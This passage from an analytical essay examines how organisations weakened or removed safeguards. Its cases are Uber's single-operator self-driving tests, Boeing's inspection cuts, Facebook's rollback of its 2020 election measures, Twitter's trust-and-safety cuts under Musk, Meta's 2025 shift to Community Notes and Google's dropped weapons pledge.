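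It is less certain that a second operator would have saved Herzberg, because that person's job involved looking at a laptop. But it is hard to imagine the first operator streaming a show with a colleague in the next seat. The NTSB similarly described the second operator as a reminder of the first one's responsibilities.

Uber had some evidence that its operators needed watching. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 of them breaking its rule on phones, although it seldom checked the video from its in-car cameras. On 13 March, five days before the crash, operations manager Robbie Miller emailed the head of the division, other executives and company lawyers. *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018) describes an 890-word warning about safety. Miller wrote that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February", according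 to *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (SiliconANGLE, 2018). He suggested putting a second person back in each car, according to *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (Leftlane News, 2018).

Miller's figure is hard to reconcile with Uber's records, which show 37 crashes and incidents in about 18 months of computer driving, most of them other drivers hitting the test cars. He may have been counting minor damage, or damage while people were driving. His remedy was sound either way. Uber had known about the phones for months, though it had only five days to act on his email.

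Uber stopped testing the day after the crash and resumed that December with two people in each car, a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away, and Volvo's braking switched on. Its engineers had changed the frequency of Uber's radars and agreed with Volvo on which system would take priority. It took them at most nine months to fix the incompatibility that had justified switching off Volvo's braking. Uber also limited its cars to 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh.

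Uber handled the one-second delay more carefully than it had handled Volvo's brakes. The delay served a protective purpose, since needless hard braking can cause a rear-end crash. Uber shortened it in steps and checked that false alarms had not increased before removing it. This was good evidence that the change was safe for cars limited to 25 mph, but not for faster ones. Uber could have tested the tablet the same way in 2017 by keeping the second person in the car for a few months and using the cameras to measure how often the driver looked away.

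### Boeing's inspectors

Boeing planned a much larger substitution than either of those in its factories. Around the end of 2018, it told its machinists' union, District 751 of the International Association of Machinists (IAM), that it would eliminate thousands of quality checks. According to *Citing audit, Boeing quality inspectors question job cuts* (Gates, 2019), the company planned to cut up to 900 inspectors' positions over two years. GeekWire put the first year's cut at 451 jobs and the total number of inspectors at more than 3,000.

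Boeing argued that it could prevent defects instead of looking for them afterwards. It was redesigning parts so that mechanics could fit them more easily, reordering the work, and bringing in robotic riveting and better tools. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Boeing's overhaul of quality controls hits inspector jobs* describes one tool, for joining a 787's wing to its fuselage, that Boeing considered accurate enough to make an inspection unnecessary. The Hill's *Despite 737 scrutiny, Boeing pushing ahead with plan to replace inspectors* quotes a company statement that Boeing was removing only "second-layer inspections for stable processes".

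The union's president, Jon Holden, said he feared layoffs. Boeing replied that it was raising production and hiring, and that displaced inspectors would move to other work, according to The Bulletin's *Boeing overhauls quality controls*. The union also objected to Boeing's evidence. Its newspaper accused the company of "essentially masking defects", according to The Herald's *Boeing revamps quality control*. It alleged that managers were pressing inspectors to have faults fixed without recording them, then showing the regulator the fall in recorded faults as a reason to cut inspections. The Herald quoted one inspector as saying that the figures looked better "only because the defects aren't being identified".

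If that is true, Boeing's proof was worthless wherever it happened. Suppose a production line makes 100 defects a month and its inspectors find and record 80 (more invented numbers). If the company halved the inspections, they might record only 40. Recorded defects would fall by half, which would look like better quality, but the number of defects that escape would triple from 20 to 60. A fair trial would have kept the old inspections running alongside the new process for a while and compared what each caught.

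The plan consisted of thousands of separate substitutions, and some were probably sound. A precise gauge may well measure a gap better than an inspector can by eye. The bigger worry is that a gauge measures only the gap, while an inspector might also notice a missing fastener nearby. Checks also become less independent when a mechanic is the only person checking his own work, which the union called the loss of "the second set of eyes".

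The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, had not approved the plan when The Hill reported on it in the spring of 2019, and its spokesman said that its oversight was "still underway". Boeing expected to transfer about 450 inspectors that year. Boeing later restored some of the inspections. IAM credited its own representatives, who had checked each area of the factory for removed inspections and pressed the company to bring them back. They found that mechanics often hadn't known that an inspection had been removed, and so had no reason to take extra care. This is the union's account of its own success, but it describes a practical obstacle to restoring any safeguard, since somebody first has to discover that it is missing.

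In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX minutes after take-off from Portland, Oregon. The aircraft landed safely and nobody was seriously hurt. NTSB found that during a repair, workers at Boeing had removed the bolts that held the plug and never put them back, OPB (2025) reported. NTSB gave the probable cause as Boeing's failure to provide enough training, guidance and oversight for staff to follow its process for removing parts, in the wording quoted by Good Morning America. That finding does not mention the inspection cuts of 2019.

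AirlineGeeks' *NTSB Releases Final Report on Alaska Door Plug Blowout* notes that investigators criticised Boeing's quality system for failing to catch the four missing bolts. According to NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*, nobody had properly documented the work on the plug, so nobody inspected its closure. Employing more inspectors alone would not have solved this, because they would have had no record that there was a plug to inspect.

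The accident is therefore weak evidence about the 2019 cuts, but good evidence that inspections should be independent of the work they check. Boeing's inspection guarded against mistakes in the repair, yet it depended on the repair crew following the procedure. An inspector who looked at every plug at a fixed point in production, whether or not anyone had recorded work on it, might have seen that the bolts were gone.

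## Temporary safeguards that end by default: Facebook after the 2020 election

Facebook switched off several election safeguards in December 2020. It offered no replacement for most of them because it had meant them to be temporary, whereas Boeing had justified its inspection cuts by pointing to better tools. The safeguards were among 63 "break glass" measures Facebook had prepared for the US presidential election in case false claims or calls for violence spread faster than its moderators could handle. It restarted many of them on 6 January 2021, while supporters of Donald Trump were inside the Capitol trying to stop Congress from certifying his defeat.

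Most of what outsiders know about Facebook's temporary election safeguards comes from two sources. The first is a set of internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed to Congress. News organisations obtained redacted copies. The second is *Social Media & the January 6th Attack on the U.S. Capitol* (2023), a 122-page draft by staff of the January 6 Committee, the House investigation into the riot. The committee left the draft out of its final report (Hendrix, 2023, *Read the January 6 Committee Social Media Report*). The draft is harsh about both the platforms and Republican leaders, but its dates for the measures come from a list in Facebook's own files.

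### How the measures worked

Facebook's software ranks the posts in each user's feed, and many of the measures moved suspect posts down the ranking instead of deleting them. One employee called one of these demotions the best tool the company had found against hate speech. If the software rated a post 10% likely to be hate speech, it demoted the post by 10%.

Facebook demoted suspected hate speech rather than deleting it because its software was poor at recognising it. For automatic deletions, Facebook used a setting at which 95% of the flagged posts broke the rules, but this caught only about 1% of the hate speech on the site. To catch even 10%, it had to accept a setting at which fewer than a quarter of the flagged posts broke the rules. If users wrote 1,000 hateful posts, the strict setting would catch ten of them and almost no innocent posts, while the loose setting would catch 100 along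 with at least 300 innocent posts. Deleting those 300 would be hard to defend, but moving them down a little does much less harm.

Facebook also stopped recommending political groups and any group less than 21 days old. It froze comments in groups where hate or incitement was common, and limited each member to 100 group invitations a day, down from a limit that may have been as high as 2,250. A "virality circuit breaker" slowed the spread of links to unfamiliar websites. After the vote, Facebook gave more weight to its quality score for news publishers, which raised traffic to outlets such as CNN and NPR, according to Deccan Herald's *Facebook reverses postelection algorithm changes that boosted news from authoritative sources*.

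These safeguards made people use the product less. A company assessment found that lower invitation limits cut accepted invitations by 16–29%, new group memberships by 3–5% and the number of groups active each day by 1–2%.

### Who decided

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, made the most important choices. In April 2020 he met a task force that wanted the proportional demotion, and he limited its strength because he feared it would reduce "meaningful social interactions", the company's main measure of engagement. He eventually allowed it at full strength, but only for emergencies. In October he delayed the demotion of low-quality news to avoid changing what people read just before the vote.

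Guy Rosen, the vice-president for integrity, oversaw the teams that built the measures. The public policy team, which also handled relations with politicians, had final approval over the election team's work. When staff asked for stronger demotions that autumn, the head of the news feed, John Hegeman, was supportive but warned that they would be "relitigating a prior decision". Staff often had to call a measure temporary to get it approved.

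### From the vote to the riot

Election day, 3 November, passed without a major incident. But the January 6 Committee's staff cite reports that violence and incitement on Facebook then rose by as much as 45%. A group called Stop the Steal, which claimed that Trump's opponents were stealing the election, gained more than 360,000 members in under a day before Facebook removed it. The company launched a second batch of measures that week.

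By early December the figures for incitement had returned to their earlier level, and Facebook set 8 December as the target for switching measures off. Employees debated each one and usually reduced it in steps over several days. The committee's staff counted at least 34 that ended after the target date. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Amid the Capitol riot, Facebook faced its own insurrection* describes an internal spreadsheet that shows up to 22, perhaps because it dates from a different time or served a different purpose.

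These are some of the dates in the committee's draft:

| Measure | Started | Ended | Restarted | Ended again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demoting posts in proportion to the likelihood of incitement | 26 October | 3 December | 6 January | 25 January |
| Freezing comments in groups with much hate or incitement | Late October | 1 December | 6 January | 29 January |
| Demoting people who repeatedly shared false claims | 5 November | 3 December | 14 January | 29 January |
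| Demoting low-quality news | 7 November | 10 December | 13 January | 16 February |
| Slowing links to unfamiliar websites | 9 October | 10 December | – | – |
| Not recommending political groups | 20 October | Kept | – | – |

Sources disagree about the limit on invitations. Michigan Public's *How the 'Stop the Steal' movement outwitted Facebook* reports that it stayed in place after the election, but the committee's draft, citing Facebook's list and a company briefing, says it ended on 16 December.

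Senator Richard Blumenthal had asked Facebook to keep its protections until Georgia's runoff on 5 January, which would decide control of the Senate. The company's leaders discussed the request on 3 December and declined, reasoning that the measures were for national events. The Markup's *In Georgia, Facebook's Changes Brought Back a Partisan News Feed* (2021), which used feeds shared by a panel of users, found that political advertisements were displacing other election news in Georgia users' feeds after Facebook lifted its ban on them.

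On 8 December an employee noticed that an "execution error" had switched off three measures too early, including the freeze on comments. Facebook left them off because they were "not likely to be obvious" and restoring them wasn't "worth the risk".

On 19 December Trump called his supporters to a protest in Washington on 6 January. Brian Fishman, who ran Facebook's policy on dangerous organisations, said he began to see "really concerning" signals immediately after 1 January. On 5 January he asked for a crisis centre to be ready the next day. Yet Facebook restarted the measures only after rioters breached the Capitol. Managers approved several of them at emergency meetings later on 6 January, according to *In internal messages, Facebook staff faulted company over Jan. 6 insurrection* (Riley, 2021).

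### The team that built the measures

The Civic Integrity team, about 300 people under Samidh Chakrabarti, had led the election work and had the most reason to defend the measures, but Facebook was breaking it up at the time. On 2 December Rosen announced that its members would join other teams in his larger organisation, a change first reported by The Information. OpenAI later dispersed a safety team in a similar way.

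Facebook said it wanted to bring the team's lessons to the rest of the company. The committee's draft partly supports this, because leaders had been discussing the change since the summer and Chakrabarti had commented on proposals. It also says other departments disliked the team. In a performance review, Rosen told Chakrabarti that to meet expectations he needed "zero drama" in his work with other teams. Chakrabarti took this as a warning against dissent.

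After the election, Chakrabarti proposed a working group to study the flood of claims that the result was illegitimate. By his account, Rosen refused because even studying the problem would "just create momentum and expectation for action". Chakrabarti wrote this in a complaint to the personnel department, so it gives only his side of the dispute, but Fishman also recalled no such study before 6 January.

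### What staff said

Many members of the integrity teams lobbied to keep the measures in place longer and to make some permanent, a former employee told NPR. Hegeman wanted to make the virality circuit breaker permanent but did not succeed. Other complaints predated the election. One employee who left in September 2020 wrote of "already built & functioning safeguards being rolled back" for fear of how outsiders would react. One example was a demotion for people who often shared misinformation, which appears to have been used, or at least proposed, as an everyday tool before it was limited to emergencies.

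On the day of the riot, an employee posted on the internal message board that "we've been fueling this fire for a long time". Another complained that leaders overrode research-based decisions.

Haugen believes that Facebook turned the measures off to put growth ahead of safety. The committee's staff agree that growth mattered, but they give more weight to fear of Republican politicians, who accused the company of censoring conservatives. The two motives are hard to separate, because a measure that demoted unreliable news could both reduce engagement and anger politicians.

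Facebook's own researchers reviewed the Stop the Steal groups in a report dated to March 2021, which BuzzFeed News later published in full. They called the company's enforcement "piecemeal". Moderators had judged each group separately and missed the movement that connected them. In November 2020, Facebook acted against only 43 of 321 Stop the Steal groups. Invitations brought in 67% of the people who joined the groups, and 0.3% of the inviters sent 30% of the invitations.

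The report is less critical of the rollback than some accounts suggest. The published text says that movements that grew on Facebook "helped incite" the riot, whereas Michigan Public describes the report as an admission that Facebook itself did. The report also found that the groups grew substantially even with limits on invitations, but it credited emergency measures with helping to contain the Patriot Party, a movement that followed Stop the Steal. After BuzzFeed News revealed the report, many employees lost access to it. A company spokesperson said the people who wrote it had shared it widely by mistake and had restricted it themselves.

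### A promise that failed through a filter

Facebook officially kept its ban on recommending political groups, which it had promised several times, once under oath to Congress. But on 19 January 2021 The Markup reported that the site was still recommending such groups, including some where members advocated violence.

An internal investigation found two faults. Facebook updated its list of political groups continuously, but the systems that made recommendations sometimes refreshed their copies only every 24 to 48 hours. The larger fault was that Facebook classified groups using only their last seven days of content, so a group came off the list if it went a week without posting anything the software considered political. About 12% of the list turned over in this way, and that turnover accounted for almost 90% of the improper recommendations that Facebook counted.

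The site could therefore recommend a group called Candace Owens for POTUS, 2024 after a quiet week. A group's name or stated purpose would have been a better guide. Facebook considered the problem "mitigated" by 25 January, and the recommendations almost disappeared. But between February and June, just under a third of The Markup's 2,315 panel members received at least one such recommendation. The first failure looks like an honest mistake, but the second is harder to excuse because the company knew by then that the filter needed watching.

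### Facebook's defence

Rosen answered the critics in October 2021 in *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day* (Rosen, 2021), where he described the temporary measures as a small part of a strategy that ran until the inauguration on 20 January. Facebook had removed militia groups, labelled false claims, directed users to accurate results and kept its election operations centre open. It turned some measures off gradually as warning signals returned to earlier levels, and left many on even after that. Rosen called it "absurd" to blame the riot on how Facebook had handled one of the measures he listed, and said responsibility lay with the people who broke the law and those who incited them.

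Nick Clegg, the vice-president for global affairs, described the measures' drawbacks to staff more fully in Facebook's *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*. He compared the measures to closing all of a town's roads because of a threat in one neighbourhood. For example, limiting live videos that software linked to the election had also suppressed ordinary, unrelated videos. Clegg said the company ended measures only after carefully analysing data. Some stayed on through February and others became permanent.

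The argument about legitimate speech is serious, as the hate speech figures show, and it is a good reason not to keep every measure forever. But it is a weaker reason for ending them on 8 December. Facebook had already accepted the restrictions for more than six weeks, and keeping them until the inauguration would have meant another six.

The claim about February is true but omits that Facebook had stopped demoting low-quality news for five weeks. Facebook restarted the demotion on 13 January and continued it until 16 February. Rosen also wrote that Facebook paused political advertising from election day to the inauguration, but did not mention the exception in Georgia.

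The claim about signals is better supported for early December, when incitement had fallen and Facebook's security staff judged, on 7 December, that the protests were "losing momentum". In an Associated Press report that The Philadelphia Inquirer republished, a company spokeswoman said that when the signals changed, "so did the measures". Facebook did lift the measures when the signals improved, but after Trump called supporters to Washington and the signals worsened, it left them off until the riot had begun.

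### Did the measures work?

The best evidence that the measures reduced false claims comes from *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024), a study of about a billion posts that American adults shared between July 2020 and February 2021. It found that the spread of misinformation fell sharply in periods of intense moderation, more than the spread of political posts in general. Lazer told Northeastern Global News that Facebook had "pulled many switches" and nobody could say which one mattered, but he thought it unlikely that misinformation would have fallen close to zero on its own just before an election.

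From 24 September to 23 December 2020, Guess and colleagues compared Facebook users given a chronological feed with users of the normal feed. Untrustworthy content made up a 40.9% smaller fraction of the normal feed. But Facebook had changed that feed during the experiment. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, a comment in Science on the disputed experiment, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) used other data from Meta, Facebook's parent company, to estimate that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by around 24% at about the time of the change.

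If the emergency measures caused all of that fall, and the fall applied throughout the experiment, the normal feed's advantage without them would have been about 22% rather than 41% (1 − 0.591/0.76). This estimate is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the periods don't match. A surge of election rumours may also have affected it. The better mix of news lasted from 3 November to 8 March, but the demotion of low-quality news was off for about eight weeks of that period, so the demotion cannot fully explain the improvement. An earlier study by Bandy and Diakopoulos found little effect from the change to news ranking, but it looked at far fewer outlets.

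Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their original paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. Several of them, including Guess, also co-wrote the later study of a billion posts, which took the emergency measures into account. The academics on that team asked Meta for more details of the measures but did not get them. In *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, critics still objected that none of the original publications from the collaboration with Meta explicitly mentioned the changes.

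Facebook staff credited demoting repeat offenders with reducing views of misinformation in groups by about 42%. But misinformation's share of all views in groups stayed flat, so the reduction may have happened simply because people were looking at groups less.

None of this shows that the rollback contributed to the riot. The studies measured what people saw and shared, and a person who sees fewer false stories may still travel to Washington. The committee's staff examined the Facebook activity of more than 300 defendants and found over 1,700 groups that had at least one defendant as a member. This shows that rioters used Facebook, but not that they would have stayed at home if the measures had continued. Trump's own calls, cable television and other websites could also have influenced them. Much of the growth of Stop the Steal came in November, when most of the measures were in effect.

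The rollback probably had at most a modest effect on the riot. It was still a poor decision given what Facebook knew, because the company had planned for a contested result and the transfer of power was six weeks away.

### Why the temporary measures ended

Rosen said there had "never been a plan to make these permanent", according to the Washington Examiner's *Facebook reveals algorithm changes that prioritize ‘authoritative’ news outlets*. Keeping a measure therefore required a new decision and a senior person to back it, while ending it required neither. Engineers still had to scale the measures back, and staff still debated them, but the people who wanted to keep them had to make the case, and nobody had to argue that the measures had failed.

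An invented example shows how much the default can matter. Suppose a committee votes every month on whether to renew a temporary safeguard, and renews it 80% of the time. The chance that the safeguard lasts a year is 0.8¹², or about 7%. Now suppose the safeguard is permanent, and the committee votes only when someone proposes removing it, which happens in one month out of ten. If the committee still votes to keep it 80% of the time, the monthly risk of losing the safeguard falls from 20% to 2%, and the chance that it lasts a year rises to about 78%.

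Before the election, Twitter had made it harder to repost other people's messages, which reduced sharing by 20%. Like Facebook, it went back to normal in December, saying the measure was no longer needed, as Bloomberg's *Facebook, Twitter Reverse Changes Meant to Curb Vote Misinformation* reported.

Calling the measures temporary helped Facebook's staff obtain some that Zuckerberg would not have accepted permanently, and some of those later became permanent. The ban on recommending political groups had unusually clear evidence behind it. Of the recommendations that users saw for political groups, 14.6% were for groups that Facebook later took down, compared with 0.8% for other groups. Facebook had also promised the ban in public. In December, Facebook kept demoting likely hate speech, but only when the software was at least 70% confident, up from 50%.

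Facebook could have still called the measures temporary but ended them more safely. It could have scheduled them to end at the inauguration, or set a level of incitement at which they would restart automatically.

After the riot, the limit on invitations went through the same process again. In February 2021 the company's growth team "urgently" asked for an end to all the emergency measures on groups. Analysts assessing the limit knew to the nearest percentage point how much it reduced invitations, but had only "anecdotal evidence" that it slowed dangerous groups. They noted that it had held back 400 people in the first Stop the Steal group on 4 November and 250 the next day. Facebook decided to use the limit only in emergencies.

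## Safeguards dropped after a change of owner or political climate

Facebook's emergency measures ended because nobody with enough power chose to renew them. Twitter in 2022 and Meta in 2025 removed safeguards that had no end date, within weeks or months of the person in charge wanting them gone. Neither Elon Musk nor Mark Zuckerberg needed anyone's consent, because Musk had taken Twitter private and Zuckerberg controls about 61% of the votes at Meta.

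### Twitter under Elon Musk

Musk completed his $44 billion purchase of Twitter, now called X, on 27 October 2022. A week later he laid off about half of its 7,500 employees, saying he had no choice because the company was losing more than $4 million a day. The purchase had worsened Twitter's finances by adding about $13 billion of debt.

Australia's eSafety Commissioner, which regulates online safety, used its legal powers to find out what happened to the safety staff. It published the company's answers in January 2024:

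| Staff worldwide | Just before the purchase | End of May 2023 | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trust and safety staff, including contractors | 4,062 | 2,849 | 30% |
| Engineers working on trust and safety | 279 | 55 | 80% |
| Moderators on the company's payroll | 107 | 51 | 52% |
| Contract moderators | 2,613 | 2,305 | 12% |

Twitter made its deepest cuts among the engineers who build the tools that find abuse and sort users' complaints. The company said it was responding 20% more slowly to reports of hateful posts and 75% more slowly to reports about direct messages. It had also reinstated 6,103 banned accounts, which the commissioner understood to be in Australia alone. Yoel Roth, the head of trust and safety, resigned two weeks after the purchase and later warned that the company no longer had enough staff for safety work, as DW reported.

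Twitter stopped enforcing its policy on Covid misinformation on 23 November, less than four weeks after the purchase. Under that policy it had suspended more than 11,000 accounts and removed nearly 100,000 pieces of content. The company made no formal announcement, according to TheWrap, and users found out five days later from a new line on a web page. KQED reported that the decision disappointed many public health officials, while a doctor known for spreading false Covid claims celebrated the end of a policy she said had silenced people.

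Twitter next dropped its Trust and Safety Council, a group of around 100 outside organisations it had set up in 2016 to advise it on problems such as hate speech, child exploitation and suicide. On 8 December three members resigned, saying that users' safety was declining, and Musk amplified criticism of them. Four days later Twitter dissolved the council by email, shortly before a scheduled meeting (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2022, *Musk's Twitter dissolves its Trust and Safety Council*). Patricia Cartes, who had formed the council as a Twitter employee, said this meant "no more checks and balances". But the council could only advise, so it had not been a check on Twitter's decisions. Musk had promised a new council to help with major decisions on moderation, then changed his mind.

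The best measurement of what followed is in *X under Musk's leadership* (Hickey, Fessler and colleagues, 2025). The researchers sampled English-language posts from January 2022 to June 2023, searched for slurs, and used software to discard posts that were probably not hateful. When they read 100 of the remaining posts, 91 were clearly harmful. The weekly number of hateful posts was about 50% higher after the purchase than before, while the number of all posts rose by 8%, so the hateful share grew by nearly 40%. Posts with a transphobic slur rose most, to more than three times their earlier level.

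Musk's policies can't explain the whole rise, because it began just before he took over. Hickey and colleagues suggest that users may have anticipated looser rules, but decline to say what caused the increase. *Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots* (2023), an earlier study of the first weeks, found that among people who posted hate, the hateful share of their posts quadrupled immediately after the purchase. Hate speech stayed above its old level for at least seven months, longer than a burst of people testing a new owner would normally last. Either weaker enforcement or a change in who was using the site would produce that pattern.

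Musk defended X's approach by saying it would limit how many people saw hateful posts instead of removing them, a policy the company called "freedom of speech, not freedom of reach". In December 2022 he said that views of hate speech were falling. Outsiders could not check this because they had no view counts from before the purchase, so Hickey and colleagues used likes as a rough stand-in for views. If X had been hiding hateful posts effectively, they should have received fewer likes, but the average per post rose slightly, from 2.4 to 2.7.

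Dropping these safeguards was expensive. Many advertisers left, and Musk said in July 2023 that advertising revenue had fallen by about half. Musk was able to accept that loss, whereas the directors of a listed company might have had to answer to shareholders for it.

### Meta in January 2025

Zuckerberg announced Meta's changes in a video on 7 January 2025, two weeks before Donald Trump returned to the presidency. Meta would stop paying outside organisations to check facts in the United States. It would also loosen its rules on what people could say about immigrants, women and transgender people, and stop scanning most posts for less serious violations unless a user reported them. Fox News quoted the aim as "reducing mistakes, simplifying our policies and restoring free expression".

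Meta's own estimates supported Zuckerberg's complaint about mistakes. Joel Kaplan, the company's head of global affairs, wrote that day that Meta had been removing millions of items daily in December 2024, and that one or two in every ten might have been errors. Even at one million removals a day, that would be 100,000 to 200,000 daily errors. Zuckerberg also said that the fact-checkers were politically biased and that Meta's rules on immigration and gender were "out of touch with mainstream discourse". He acknowledged that, with the changes, "we're going to catch less bad stuff".

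Critics saw a different motive. Trump had threatened Zuckerberg with prison in a book published the previous year, and when a reporter asked whether the changes were a response to his threats, Trump said "probably". Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* argued that Zuckerberg was giving Trump what he wanted in return for a fresh start. Platformer's later article *How Meta’s take on Community Notes misses the mark* cited both fear of Trump and frustration with high error rates as motives. That seems the fairest reading, since Meta could have had both.

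Meta did not consult its Oversight Board on the changes, according to Engadget's *Oversight Board tells Meta expanding Community Notes outside of US*. Meta funds the board to review its content decisions. The board's rulings on individual posts bind the company, but its policy advice does not. In April 2025 the board said that Meta had announced the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", and had not said what human rights review it had done, if any. Twitter had dissolved its council with one email. The Oversight Board was harder to abolish because Meta had put its funding into a trust, but the trust gave the board no say in the decision.

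The same announcement, the Oversight Board's *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*, complicates Zuckerberg's case for looser rules. A majority agreed with Meta's decision to leave up two provocative videos about transgender people, one about bathrooms and one about sport. The January changes did not affect that outcome, so the old rules already allowed much of the debate he wanted to permit. In another case, Meta wrongly removed a drag artist's video over a term the artist had used self-referentially, which the rules allowed. Loosening the rule would not have prevented that mistake, because Meta had misapplied it.

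### Notes instead of fact-checkers

Meta ended its American fact-checking in April 2025, three months after announcing the decision. Fact-checkers had rated viral posts, and Meta had then labelled the false ones and shown them to fewer people. The replacement, Community Notes, relies on volunteers who write short notes and rate each other's. An algorithm publishes a note only if enough contributors who usually disagree find it helpful. This makes it harder for one political side to take over the system, but it also makes the most divisive claims the hardest to correct. Unlike the earlier fact-checks, notes don't reduce a post's reach.

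The evidence is mixed on whether Meta's Community Notes cover as much as the fact-checking programme they replaced. *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) examined Instagram posts that the news agency AFP had fact-checked in the United States since April 2025, and found notes on only 3.0% of them, compared with 20.5% on X. Meta replied that notes label twice as many posts a day as the old programme did, and that its system is newer than X's. Both claims about coverage can be true if volunteers write about different posts from the ones professionals choose. Mantzarlis has a stake because he once ran the fact-checkers' international network, but the posts without notes included false claims about important subjects, including children's vaccines and voter fraud.

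Meta's own numbers are hard to interpret. In September 2026, Meta reported more than 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 notes. *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026) calculates a rate of 0.036 published notes per contributor. Over a year and a half, 50,000 notes is about 90 a day across three platforms. Meta also said that more than 200 million Americans saw a note in July, so some notes reach a lot of people.

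Community Notes, Meta's replacement for professional fact-checking, often rely on it, as the Oversight Board pointed out in a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). If Meta stops paying for that work and some fact-checking organisations shrink, the volunteers who write notes will have less to cite.

Meta also did not prove that notes worked before it gave up the old system. When it asked the Oversight Board in 2025 how to expand them abroad, it described them as at an "early stage of product development", with limited data from the United States. The board replied in March 2026, in *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, that notes could enhance free expression, but that it had "serious doubts" about how far they could deal with harmful misinformation, because they appear late and in small numbers.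 It also advised leaving out countries with repressive records and weak civil societies until Meta could show that it protected contributors' privacy.

Outside the United States, Meta renewed its fact-checking contracts for 2026 at lower funding, according to press reports cited by the board. In *Community Notes PAO*, a formal reply to the board updated in June, Meta agreed to implement the advice on choosing countries "in part". It said it would still remove misinformation likely to contribute to imminent physical harm or to interfere with political processes. On 9 September, Meta began testing notes in 16 Latin American countries as a step towards ending fact-checking there, but gave no date for ending it, The Straits Times reported. The countries include Venezuela and Nicaragua, which is hard to reconcile with the board's advice. On 10 September, the board asked Meta not to treat notes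 as a direct replacement for fact-checking.

### Fewer mistakes, or fewer removals?

Meta soon reported fewer enforcement mistakes in the United States. Its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) reported a drop of about half, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reported a drop of more than 75% since the effort began. But Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* noted that total removals had fallen too. SMEX, a digital rights group based in Beirut, argued that mistakes fell partly because Meta was looking for fewer violations.

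Suppose a company removes 1,000 posts, 150 of them wrongly, then cuts back to 380 removals, 38 of them wrong. Its mistakes fall by about 75%, which is a real gain for the people who would have lost those posts. But it now removes only 342 posts that break the rules, down from 850, and the share of removals that are correct rises only from 85% to 90%.

The share of removals that were correct has risen, though less dramatically than the number of mistakes has fallen. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* for the first half of 2026 puts it at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram worldwide, while Kaplan's estimate for December 2024 implied between 80% and 90%. But a bug in late 2025 briefly more than doubled wrongful removals, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026*. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that people who lost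 their accounts by mistake could often appeal only to another AI system.

Meta's main measure of harm is prevalence, the share of views that go to posts that break its rules. In early 2025 the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%, and that of bullying rose slightly. Meta attributed a rise in violent content that year to the changes it had made to reduce mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* attributed some increases largely to changes in how the company trained its reviewers. Meta attributed a rise in 2026 to world events.

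Prevalence is a nearly useless test of the new policy on hateful speech. If Meta stops banning an insult, posts containing it no longer count as violations, so prevalence can stay flat or even fall while users see more abuse. Outside counts avoid that problem but have others. Hutchinson's *Meta’s lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (2026) reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group and long-standing critic of Meta, found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. eNCA's *Threats to US lawmakers spiked after Meta eased moderation* (2026) describes a steep rise in violent threats against politicians. Meta denies that its changes fuelled antisemitic content, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*. Political events could account for some of the increase, and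 only Meta has the data to separate their effect from that of the policy change.

### Google's pledge on weapons

Google's promise not to build AI for weapons came out of a staff protest. In 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract under which Google's software helped analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. That June its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI principles that ruled out several applications, including weapons and any surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

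Google deleted the list on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote in a blog post about the new principles that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. In place of the list, Google promised human oversight and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

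Hassabis was an awkward person to announce this because DeepMind's leaders had obtained a commitment, when Google bought the laboratory in 2014, that the military would never use their technology, according to Time. In May 2024, about 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts. Some staff also criticised the deletion, but no protest on the scale of 2018 followed, and Google did not restore the list.

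Nobody can measure the harm from deleting a promise the way Hickey and colleagues measured hate speech. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and in December it made Google's Gemini available to military staff. Much of that is office work the old pledge would have allowed. Pichai had said in 2018 that Google would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training, so the pledge was always narrower than many people assumed.

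Google was also following its rivals. In January 2024 OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policies, though it kept one on developing weapons. That December it announced a partnership with the defence company Anduril on systems to stop drones. Anthropic made exceptions for some government intelligence work in 2024, and Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies that November, the day before the presidential election. Trump's victory can't explain most of these changes, because they came before it. The war in Ukraine, competition with China and the size of the defence budget are better explanations. By early 2026 the government was pressing for even fewer limits. OpenAI agreed to supply models for classified work, while Anthropic refused to drop its limits on domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

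Each company that gave in made it harder for the others to keep their conditions, because customers who can buy elsewhere have less reason to accept them. The American gun industry went through a harsher version of this about 25 years earlier.

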